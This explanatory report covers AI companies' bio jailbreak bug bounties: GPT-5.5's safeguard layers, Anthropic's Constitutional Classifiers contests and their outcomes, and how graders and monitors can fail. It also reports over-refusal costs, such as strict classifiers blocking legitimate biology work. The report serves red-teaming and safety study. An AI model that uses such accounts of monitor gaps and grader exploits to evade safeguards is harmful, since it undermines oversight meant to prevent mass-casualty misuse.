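# OpenAI's Bio Bug Bounty for GPT-5.5

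## Background: biological misuse, jailbreaks and OpenAI's layers of safeguards

On April 23, 2026, OpenAI invited outside researchers to try to break the biological safeguards of its new model, GPT-5.5. On the application page, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first researcher to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five questions of a private biosafety test. Only people OpenAI had vetted could take part. In July, OpenAI turned the contest into a standing private program and raised the reward (OpenAI, 2026).

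### Why laboratory know-how is the worry

Published protocols leave out much of what working biologists know. Two people can follow the same written steps and only one of them gets a result, because the other made a small mistake that the text does not mention. Usually an experienced colleague spots it. Language models can now do part of that colleague's job, which helps a graduate student and could also help someone who means harm. OpenAI tests its models for this ability. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes troubleshooting questions whose answers only people who have tried the procedure would know.

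A year earlier, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) warned that people with minimal expertise might use a model to recreate known biological threats, and that highly skilled people might use one to help make weapons. The abilities involved are "dual-use", meaning that they can help both a vaccine laboratory and an attacker. OpenAI considered the need for physical access to labs and sensitive materials a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one. It also acknowledged that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how an attacker would proceed, and cannot predict real misuse with certainty.

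### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to decide how much protection a model needs. The second version (2025) applied when GPT-5.5 came out. It covers severe harm, by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI) and sets two thresholds in each.

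In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give "novices" meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI counts the help only if it lets the novice do more than they could have done with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

The Critical level is much higher, and a model can reach it in either of two ways. It could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's list. Or, if connected to tools and equipment, it could carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention.

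OpenAI may release a High model only with security controls and safeguards against misuse that, in its words, "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model is Critical in biology, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be adequate. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

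OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in biology, as it had rated its flagship models since the summer of 2025. The rating is partly a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the company applied the safeguards to GPT-5, released in August 2025, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. So someone who gets past a High model's safeguards has not necessarily gained the means to cause such harm. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in any area in September 2026, when it gave Astra that rating for cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

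*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, criticizes the High threshold as vague because the definition leaves open whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The commentary expresses only mild concern about the danger itself, at least for models that a company runs on its own servers and can withdraw. It predicts that small-scale misuse will occur and be noticed before anything larger happens. OpenAI, by contrast, considers it unacceptable in biology to wait for an incident before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

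### Jailbreaks, and why a reusable one matters more

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help that its safeguards are meant to withhold. Most jailbreaks are narrow, so a wording that works for one forbidden question may fail on the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model after GPT-5.5, defines a universal jailbreak as one that works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each.

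The difference matters because OpenAI hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it is less concerned about a single bad answer. When it released GPT-5, OpenAI said this process would likely take weeks or months, and for that reason it made preventing universal jailbreaks the core of its work on biological safeguards.

An attacker who needs forbidden help with 20 separate steps might have to find 20 narrow jailbreaks, but only one universal jailbreak, which could be pasted in 20 times within a few minutes. OpenAI hired 19 people with biology doctorates to attack GPT-5 through its programming interface (the API, which lets other software use the model). They spent about 380 hours and filed 46 reports of possible jailbreaks, or roughly 8.2 hours per report. At that rate, and assuming both kinds take equally long to find, 20 narrow jailbreaks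 would take 164 hours and a universal one would take 8.2.

Those hours are surely too low for a real attacker. Only 3 of the 46 reports contained specific information that OpenAI thought practically useful for weapons development, and the company says its monitoring software would have blocked that information. A universal jailbreak is also presumably harder to find than a narrow one. But the ratio matters more here, and it gets worse for the defender when the risk of getting caught is included. If each search for a new jailbreak carries a 10% chance that OpenAI closes the attacker's account, the attacker has a 90% chance of getting through one search but only about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of getting through 20.

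This calculation could be wrong for two reasons. The attacker still has to use the jailbreak 20 times, and monitoring software could detect any of those uses. And an attacker who is stuck at only one step gains nothing from a reusable jailbreak, because a narrow one would be enough. The case for concentrating on universal jailbreaks therefore depends on the hypothesis that causing biological harm takes sustained help. That seems plausible given how laboratory work goes, but OpenAI has not published a test of it.

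### The layers of safeguards

OpenAI combines several safeguards by training the model to withhold dangerous help, using software to check its inputs and outputs, and monitoring users' accounts. The GPT-5 system card has the fullest public description of these measures for biology. It summarizes an internal report and leaves out details that attackers could use.

**Refusal training.** The innermost layer is the model's own behavior. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to refuse every request for help with weaponization, and never to give detailed, actionable help on dangerous dual-use topics. On those topics, the model may still answer at a high level, leaving out the detail that would make the answer usable in a laboratory. OpenAI adopted this method, called safe completions, because a model that must either comply or refuse depends heavily on judging the user's intent, which people can hide.

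Training alone does not make every response safe. On a set of difficult prompts written by red-teamers (hired attackers) with relevant doctorates, OpenAI found that GPT-5's larger "thinking" version responded safely 92.1% of the time. The outer layers have to deal with the other 7.9%.

A two-tier monitor surrounds the model. The lower tier, a topic classifier, is a small, fast program that sorts conversations by whether they are about biology, not by whether they are dangerous. It limits the slower, more compute-intensive second check to conversations that might need it. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96% of biology-related material (its recall), and 73.7% of what it flagged was about biology (its precision). A classifier in this position should err toward flagging too much, because a false alarm uses only some computing time, while anything it misses never reaches the second check.

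The upper tier, called the safety reasoner, is a second language model trained to compare flagged content with OpenAI's list of biological threats. The list distinguishes among weaponization (which has hardly any legitimate use), high-risk dual-use work, and general scientific explanation. The safety reasoner lets the user see an answer or blocks it, depending on the answer's category. For GPT-5, the two tiers covered all traffic to the thinking models and scanned the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools, and its final answers.

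OpenAI tested the safety reasoner on deliberately hard material, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. In this test, the reasoner caught 83.8% of the dangerous content. Of everything it flagged, 64.7% was dangerous and the other 35.3% was safe. OpenAI accepted this tradeoff and said the system would sometimes block safe uses.

Multiplying these figures does not give a reliable estimate of how many prompts would get past every layer, because the test sets differ and an attacker works to make the layers fail together. Training lets through about 8 in 100 of the hardest prompts, and the two tiers together miss about 20 in 100, so perhaps 1.6 in 100 would get past everything if the layers failed independently. Outside testing gives a better idea of how well the layers work together. Before the release of GPT-5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found several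 jailbreaks that overcame the model's training but produced answers that the monitor flagged. It also found one that evaded every layer, which OpenAI was patching when it published the card. The institute had seen the monitor's design and the safety reasoner's working notes, which an ordinary attacker would not see.

**Account enforcement** acts on the user, while the layers above act within a conversation. Automated systems scan conversations for signs that somebody is trying to create a biological threat, and experts in the field review the serious cases. OpenAI can ban the user, tries to stop banned users from returning under other accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases.

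Enforcement is harder when the user reaches the model through another company's product, because OpenAI sees the developer's account and not the individual. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced the safety identifier, a label that developers can attach to each of their users. *Safety checks*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, explains that the company may restrict or block an identifier over suspicious biological or chemical activity. The page also warns developers to keep blocked users from opening new accounts. Enforcement matters to the argument about universal jailbreaks because it is meant to catch, over weeks, the persistent attacker whom the monitor misses on a given day.

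**Access for vetted biologists.** Cautious safeguards can hinder people who study dangerous pathogens, so OpenAI loosens the restrictions for some of them. In August 2025 it was building a Life Science Research Special Access Program for customers in areas such as biodefense. Members would get detailed answers on dual-use topics, but help with weaponization would stay blocked. By July 2026 this had become Trusted Access for Biology Research, in which OpenAI reviews the institution and the intended use before granting access. OpenAI says its monitoring and its blocks on the highest-risk help remain in place.

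Working out how much of this applied to GPT-5.5 requires comparing several cards. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI states that it applied the biological safeguards described in the GPT-5 card, but it describes only the cybersecurity safeguards in detail. OpenAI (2026) updated the card on April 24 with more on safeguards in the API but did not change the section on biological safeguards. The GPT-5.6 card gives some of the missing details.

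| Layer | What the GPT-5.5 card has on it for biology | What other cards add |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Mentioned in the account of safeguard tests, without a description | Method in the GPT-5 card; scores for GPT-5.5 in the GPT-5.6 card |
| Topic classifier | Nothing specific | Design in the GPT-5 card; the GPT-5.6 card confirms that GPT-5.5 had one |
| Safety reasoner | Named, as the "safety reasoning classifier" | Design in the GPT-5 card; the GPT-5.6 card confirms its use |
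| Account enforcement | Described for cybersecurity only | Biology version in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 cards |
| Vetted access | Described for cybersecurity only | Biology version in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 cards |

GPT-5.5 very likely had all five layers in some form. But the recall and precision figures above are for the monitor OpenAI used in 2025, and the company may have retrained either of its tiers since. GPT-5.5 did not have the classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6.

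### Red-teaming, bug bounties and the trouble with fixing a jailbreak

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. OpenAI noted in 2025 that most people who are good at breaking models cannot judge whether a model's answers about biology are dangerous, and that most biologists have no practice in breaking models. It hired both kinds of expert and paired them for the most sophisticated tests.

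A bug bounty opens such testing to a wider group and pays by result. Software companies have run them for decades. The company lists the products that outsiders may attack, and anyone who finds a flaw sends in the steps to reproduce it. Engineers confirm and fix the flaw, and the company pays a reward that usually depends on how serious it was. The approach suits ordinary software well. If a website shows one customer another's records, everyone can agree that this is a bug, and after the repair an engineer can repeat the reported steps to see whether the records still appear.

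It is less clear how to fix a jailbreak, or whether the fix has worked. No single line of code is at fault, because the behavior results from the model's training as a whole. OpenAI can retrain the model, adjust the monitor or ban the account, but any of these may stop the reported prompt while a similar one still works. OpenAI calls jailbreaks "endemic" to AI models and expects that some universal ones will exist for any model. It says it aims to make them hard to find.

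In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of GPT-5.6, the best universal jailbreak from its automated search at first succeeded on 10% of the test tasks. After OpenAI worked further on the safeguards, that jailbreak succeeded on none, which shows that the company can block a particular attack. However, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one the institute reported, but the institute still expected more testing to find similar ones.

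Judging whether a jailbreak has succeeded is difficult because an answer can break the rules and still be vague, wrong or no more useful than a textbook. Testers therefore grade answers against a rubric, a written list of what a harmful response would have to contain, but this grading can be wrong. In a campaign against GPT-5 on Gray Swan's platform, participants made 28,367 attempts against ten rubrics, and 277 of these counted as high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI then reviewed 60 examples and concluded that its monitor would have blocked 58 of them and that the rubric had wrongly marked the other two as harmful. OpenAI may well be right, but it was judging its own system. An outsider would need to see the rubrics and the answers to check its conclusion, and biosecurity researchers prefer to keep that sort of material private.

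Bounties are also part of OpenAI's case for releasing its models. In the GPT-5 system card, the company acknowledged that someone might discover an unknown universal jailbreak after launch. It judged the risk acceptable because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who sought prohibited biological information might lose their accounts, and it expected its bug bounty and rapid-repair programs to address any that were found. OpenAI likewise intended the GPT-5.5 bounty to test whether a reproducible universal jailbreak could override the released model's biological safeguards, so that it could respond quickly if someone found one.

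## 2024 and 2025: the first bounties for universal jailbreaks

On August 8, 2024, almost a year before OpenAI's first contest, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced rewards of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), the company would accept only flaws that were repeatable and could produce many kinds of bad output. Anthropic already ran a private bounty for its released models with HackerOne, a company that manages such programs. The new bounty covered safeguards Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* defined a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. OpenAI later used a version of the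 same test.

### Anthropic's 2024 bounty

Participants attacked Constitutional Classifiers, a system that adds two language models to Claude. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks Claude's answer as it appears. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second model estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate is too high. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic had a model write example exchanges for each item on the list, translated and reworded them, and trained the classifiers on the results. Staff can edit the list and retrain the classifiers to cover new dangers.

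About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, including professors, professional red-teamers and newcomers. Participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden CBRN questions (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). Anthropic told them how the defenses worked. For most of the program, it also told them which of their answers had passed and then let them resubmit once. An answer passed if it earned at least half the points of an average answer from a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to help but not to avoid harm.

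None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. Sharma and colleagues also applied a stricter standard that required answers to be about as detailed as the helpful-only model's. By that standard, the best report passed on five questions, and the best participant passed on six across all their reports combined.

Anthropic based its payments on the number of questions answered, so it paid out $95,000 even though nobody got all ten answered. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 participants as active and estimated from usage logs and surveys that these participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Average pay was therefore about $20 an hour. The hours may be an overestimate because the calculation relies partly on participants' own reports.

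The classifiers held up well, but Anthropic had set them to be very strict. They would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, making it close to unusable.

### The public challenge of February 2025

On February 3, 2025, Anthropic opened a public demo with eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Two days later it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days.

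Anthropic judged only one of the four jailbreaks universal, according to its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It called another borderline because the participant had supplied parts of an answer and had to change the jailbreak substantially for some questions. The company paid $55,000 in all, including $25,000 in extra prizes for the two people who had passed every level without winning an announced prize. The universal jailbreak came from this public challenge, although Anthropic's later post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes it to a bug bounty program. The invited testers of 2024 had found no universal jailbreaks.

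Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives 339 as the number of people who got past the classifiers on the first question, while HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives it as the total number of participants. By Anthropic's account, the four winners were therefore 1.2% of those who solved the first question, and a smaller share of everyone who tried.

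Anthropic estimated that participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. The four winners needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average, or only about 200 of those hours in total. The 50-hour average is a better guide than the 3,700-hour total to how long such safeguards would hold against a skilled attacker.

Anthropic's "universal jailbreak" was a general approach, not a fixed piece of text, and even a successful one needed reworking from one question to the next. People who had seven answers took at least three more hours to get the eighth, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader. This weakens the argument that an attacker could paste in a universal jailbreak at every step of a project within minutes.

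A real attacker would also have no grader. As Anthropic points out, they could check an answer only by trying to follow it, which is far slower. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in a live product it could have investigated suspicious users and updated the defenses. Both differences made the demo easier to beat than a real product.

### The bounty for Anthropic's stronger models

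Anthropic ran another private bounty in May 2025 to test updated classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak related to CBRN weapons. The program closed on May 18. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as a precaution, because the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Participants moved to an ongoing, invitation-only bounty on Opus 4.

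The ongoing bounty initially paid between $1,500 and $26,000, with higher rewards for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and produced better answers. Anthropic calculated that a skilled red-teamer who needed 50 hours to find a top-quality universal jailbreak would earn $520 an hour. Across all participants in the public challenge, successful or not, the prizes came to about $15 per hour of work. The company also planned to watch for black markets in jailbreaks, since a bounty is less useful if finders can sell their work elsewhere for more.

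Anthropic has published less about what this bounty found. It reported that the bounty and its other red-teaming had together found several jailbreaks that could extract relevant information, that most of these produced badly degraded answers, and that it had a fix for each. It did not say which jailbreaks came from the bounty.

Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on 10 to 20% of days, or fewer. The bounty is meant to help keep that share low by getting jailbreaks reported to the company quickly. Anthropic then retrains its classifiers on many variations of the reported attack.

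To test this kind of repair, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the 2024 bounty and split them by date. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The result is encouraging, but both halves came from the same group of people attacking the same system. An entirely new kind of attack might survive the retraining, and Anthropic acknowledges that some will.

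A redesigned system followed in January 2026. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts to break it over more than 1,700 hours, and Anthropic reported one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. HackerOne again supported the testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system.

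People without an invitation have fewer options. Anthropic's public security bounty covers flaws in infrastructure and code. Under its policy of May 7, 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from that bounty and asks people to email them to a separate address. Anthropic also has a web form, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, for universal jailbreaks that concern biological threats, but the form does not mention a reward. In 2026 the company opened a HackerOne program for jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, a newer model, but the program covers only cybersecurity.

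### OpenAI's contests for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI announced its contest for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The rules in OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions on biological and chemical safety. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got all ten answered from a clean chat, with no earlier messages, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several prompts. It could also give smaller awards for partial success at its discretion.

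OpenAI invited some red-teamers from a list of people it trusted and took applications from others, who had to describe their track record and submit a 150-word plan. Applications closed on July 29, the day testing began. Participants signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covering all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications.

The GPT-5 contest used the same format of questions and prizes. Applications opened on August 25, 2025, and testing began on September 16. LatestLY's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Programme* (2025) gave the application deadline as September 8, but OpenAI's final application page, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), gives September 15, so OpenAI seems to have extended it by a week.

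OpenAI made one change to the winning condition in its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), requiring the prompt to work "without prompting moderation". The company does not define the phrase there, but it presumably rules out a prompt that gets past the model's training and then sets off the monitor. In effect, the contest invited outsiders to look for another jailbreak like the one the UK AI Security Institute had found before launch, which evaded every layer of safeguards.

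OpenAI's $25,000 prize required the same prompt to work on every question, while Anthropic accepted a strategy that needed some adapting. OpenAI's rule was stricter in that respect. But OpenAI did not specify on its contest pages how detailed an answer had to be or who would grade it, so the two companies' tests cannot be ranked by difficulty.

OpenAI does not report an outcome on either contest page. It names no winner and gives no figures for participants, hours or payments. Perhaps nobody cleared the ten questions, or somebody did and OpenAI fixed the flaw quietly, but the NDA prevents participants from saying which. OpenAI also mentions the two contests on the page for its public safety bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, as examples of private campaigns it runs from time to time.

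| Contest | Who could enter | Questions | Condition for the top prize | Top prize | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 405 invited people | 10 on CBRN weapons | All ten, with half the helpful-only model's detail | $15,000 | Nobody cleared all ten; $95,000 paid |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Anyone | 8 on chemical weapons | All eight, with a universal jailbreak | $20,000 | Four cleared all eight, one with a universal jailbreak; $55,000 paid |
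| Anthropic, from May 2025 | Invited people | A test set of unstated size | Verified universal jailbreak | $25,000, later $26,000 | Several jailbreaks, reported together with those from other testing |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Vetted people under NDA | 10 on biology and chemistry | All ten, with one prompt from a clean chat | $25,000 | None on the contest page |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, September 2025 | Vetted people under NDA | 10 on biology and chemistry | All ten, with one prompt from a clean chat and without prompting moderation | $25,000 | None on the contest page |

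### Deciding who has won

Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak depends heavily on the scoring. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that draws out highly detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. Their bounty required answers to all ten questions, but only half the detail, so a participant with nine excellent answers could still lose. Nine reports met the bar on more than six questions, and a more lenient judge might have counted the best of them as universal.

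Sharma and colleagues argue that many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest. The most successful testers mostly exploited the grading, for instance by getting very long answers that picked up points through volume. The researchers also ran a random tenth of the bounty's prompts against Claude with different levels of protection. The model gave a passing answer only about 16% of the time with no safety training, 14% with safety training, and 0.5% with safety training and both classifiers.

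The 16% is surprisingly low for a model that refuses almost nothing. Sharma and colleagues think testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers, so even this model no longer gave the answers the grader was checking for. This is partly evidence that the classifiers worked, because they had made it hard to ask the questions plainly. But it also means that many of the failed attempts would have failed against any model.

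Scores from the public challenge are also weak evidence of how good jailbroken answers could have become. Successful jailbreaks usually scored lower than the helpful-only model, averaging about 69% of its score across the eight questions, and Anthropic took this as a sign that jailbreaks make a model less capable. But on six of the eight questions, the jailbreaks' average was within 0.2 points of the pass mark, so participants evidently stopped once they had passed, as Anthropic itself says is likely.

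The pass mark also varied relative to the helpful-only model's average score. Participants needed 4 points on both the second and sixth questions, but the model averaged 4.4 on the second and 9.6 on the sixth.

Automatic graders also make mistakes. Anthropic used Claude to grade the public challenge, and Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. After a review, Anthropic concluded that a better procedure would have changed 0.26% of all grading decisions. With so few finalists, a single wrong decision could change the result of the contest. Anthropic regraded the two people who had passed seven questions and failed the eighth, and neither became a winner.

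One report in the 2024 bounty at first looked like a complete success. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. They did not count the report, because the classifier had worked. An attacker could still exploit such an error, and by May 2025 Anthropic had decided to accept jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

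A graded scale would avoid some of these all-or-nothing decisions. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with five levels of severity. It takes into account how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. Under a scale like this, a jailbreak that worked on nine questions out of ten could still rate as severe.

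### The cost in refused questions

A system that refuses everything can't be jailbroken, so a bounty result means little unless the refusal rate is also reported. After the 2024 bounty, Anthropic expanded its list of harmless content and adjusted the classifiers' thresholds. With the same CBRN rules, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. A version for chemical weapons alone raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. That version also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

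This version still stopped more than 95% of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude on its own. So Anthropic could get most of the protection, at least against automated attacks, without refusing nearly half of all conversations. By January 2026, it had cut the added computation to about 1% and the refusal rate for harmless questions to 0.05%, measured over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

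These averages cover all users, most of whom never ask about toxins or viruses. Those who do are refused far more often. Sharma and colleagues found the increase more noticeable on chemistry questions. When Anthropic tested its rapid repairs, the rate of false alarms on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A company that patches every reported jailbreak this way could gradually make its model worse for biologists. Anthropic proposes avoiding this by also training on plenty of harmless biology.

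Anthropic considered the danger serious enough to launch Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these diversions by about 85%. Anthropic still diverted questions on dual-use subjects such as virology, and conceded that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

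OpenAI's two contest pages give no refusal rates. The false-alarm rate for GPT-5's safety reasoner was measured on deliberately hard material, so it is a poor guide to what ordinary users experience. Even if OpenAI had announced that nobody won, outsiders would not have known how much legitimate biology the safeguards had blocked.

### The limits of a fixed list of questions

Some questions are much harder to get answered than others. In the 2024 bounty, more than 30 reports passed the easiest question and only four passed the hardest. When winning requires an answer to every question, the hardest one largely decides the result. If the public challenge had ended after seven questions, six participants would have cleared it instead of four. The number of questions OpenAI chose, ten in 2025 and five for GPT-5.5 in 2026, therefore matters less than which questions it chose, and those are private.

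Organizers also have to choose questions that are safe to share. Anthropic did so for its 2024 test, which makes sense with 405 participants. But Sharma and colleagues recommend questions close to what a malicious person would need answered. The more realistic a question is, the fewer people a company can safely show it to. Vetting and NDAs, like OpenAI's, can ease this conflict, but they also keep other researchers from judging how good the questions were.

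Results may not carry over to another subject or system. The public challenge was about chemical weapons, while the classifiers Anthropic first put on Claude Opus 4 dealt only with biological ones. Anthropic warned that the production classifiers might be easier to beat because they were smaller than those in the challenge and it had tuned them to refuse less.

Estimating real danger from a score requires further assumptions. Sharma and colleagues sketched a model in which an attacker must complete several steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, a figure based on their most successful tester. If the attacker needed detailed answers at all ten of ten steps, the chance of success would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. With 20 steps, it would be about 0.004%.

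Those numbers probably understate the risk considerably. They are calculated as if the steps were independent and equally hard, and as if an attacker couldn't try again, work out a missing detail or find it in a library. The researchers present the model only as an illustration, and their own version allows for partial answers.

A list of questions also suits a chatbot better than an agent. Sharma and colleagues note that their bounty tested only a chatbot with preset questions and did not address other uses. OpenAI's first contest tested a product that could browse websites and carry out long tasks, but entrants still won by getting it to answer ten questions.

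## GPT-5.5 before launch: its biology rating and the tests of its safeguards

OpenAI carried GPT-5.5's High rating in biology over from the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. In the April 23 system card, OpenAI writes that it is "continuing to treat" the new model as High, and it does not name a test result that decided the rating. The company had rated GPT-5 High as a precaution in 2025, so it would have needed strong evidence to give a later, more capable model a lower rating. The card's tests still show what kinds of laboratory help GPT-5.5 was good at and who might benefit.

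OpenAI rates biology and chemistry together but focuses its testing on biology, where it thinks an attack could do more harm. It ran seven biology tests on GPT-5.5. It warns that the scores are a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more ability.

The launch card shows the results of four of the tests only in charts, so their exact scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which the company published in June for a version of GPT-5.5 with extra biology training. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5, run with roughly ten times the computation.

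| Test | Task | Baseline or threshold | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions, some with images | 22.1% (median expert) | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 short-answer questions on published protocols | 54% (expert consensus) | 37.3% | 36.7% |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on unwritten know-how | 80% (expert consensus) | 78.3% | 81.7% |
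| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short-answer questions on unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | 44.1% | 49.6% |
| Biochemistry knowledge | Questions on molecules, reactions and DNA | 30-point rise over GPT-5.4 Thinking | 32.3% (up 1.4 points) | 39.3% (up 8.3 points) |
| Protein binding | Find the one working protein among five | 50% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DNA design | Beat a free design program | 80% of contests | 13.8% | 16.5% |

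### Troubleshooting tests and the novice

The High threshold is about novices. The first four tests in the table measure help with failed experiments, so they are the most relevant to the rating.

The virology questions come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem, and the model must select every answer that applies. GPT-5.5 scored more than twice the median expert's score.

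For ProtocolQA, OpenAI took multiple-choice questions written by FutureHouse, a research organization, and removed the answer choices. Each question gives a commonly published protocol with a serious error added, describes the failed result and asks for a fix. GPT-5.5 and every other model in the comparison scored well below the baseline set by 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience.

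OpenAI wrote the tacit knowledge questions with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, and has never published them. Some cover things a person could learn only by knowing people in the field, and others cover things a person could learn only by trying the procedure. GPT-5.5 came within two points of the experts, and GPT-5.5 Pro outscored them by about the same margin.

This result depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. GPT-5.5 declined some of the questions or answered them only in general terms, and OpenAI scores such responses both as failures, which gives the 78.3%, and as successes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers a faster model released in May, reports that this model and the company's other recent ones score just above 80% when refusals count as successes. GPT-5.5's actual knowledge, which is what would matter to someone with a working jailbreak, presumably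 corresponds to a score between the two.

TroubleshootingBench is probably the best of the four for judging how much a model could help a novice, because the model can't have memorized the answers. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They wrote three questions about each procedure, each introducing a realistic mistake and describing what went wrong. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI set its threshold at their 80th percentile score. GPT-5.5 scored almost eight points above that.

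GPT-5.5 passed two of the four baselines, narrowly missed one and clearly missed another. The baselines are not equally demanding, since a median expert is easier to beat than one at the 80th percentile, and a consensus of experts is presumably harder to beat than most of its members. GPT-5.5 also scored lower on ProtocolQA than on TroubleshootingBench, even though the ProtocolQA procedures are public and their errors are glaring, and OpenAI does not explain why.

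The company also does not publish a rule for turning these scores into a rating. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 Instant as High too, even though it scored below the 36.4% threshold on TroubleshootingBench and the expert baseline on ProtocolQA. OpenAI therefore seems to use the thresholds to inform its judgment, but not as strict cutoffs.

None of the seven tests measured novices. To apply the definition of High literally, OpenAI would have to give a laboratory task to people with basic training, let some of them use GPT-5.5 and limit the others to the tools available in 2021. A high score on written questions could overstate the help a novice would get, because the questions include an expert's clear description of what went wrong. A novice may not notice the detail that matters, or may not be able to carry out the fix. The scores could also understate the help, because a novice can ask follow-up questions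 for weeks, while these tests allow only one answer.

The June card gives one indication of how much higher the launch scores could have been. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 further on life-science data and taught it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. It scored 53.3% on TroubleshootingBench, nine points more than GPT-5.5. Some of that gain may come from new knowledge and some from fewer refusals, but the published scores don't separate the two. OpenAI gives the model only to organizations it has approved.

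### Design tests and the expert

The other three tests bear more on experts, and so on the Critical threshold. GPT-5.5 did poorly on all three.

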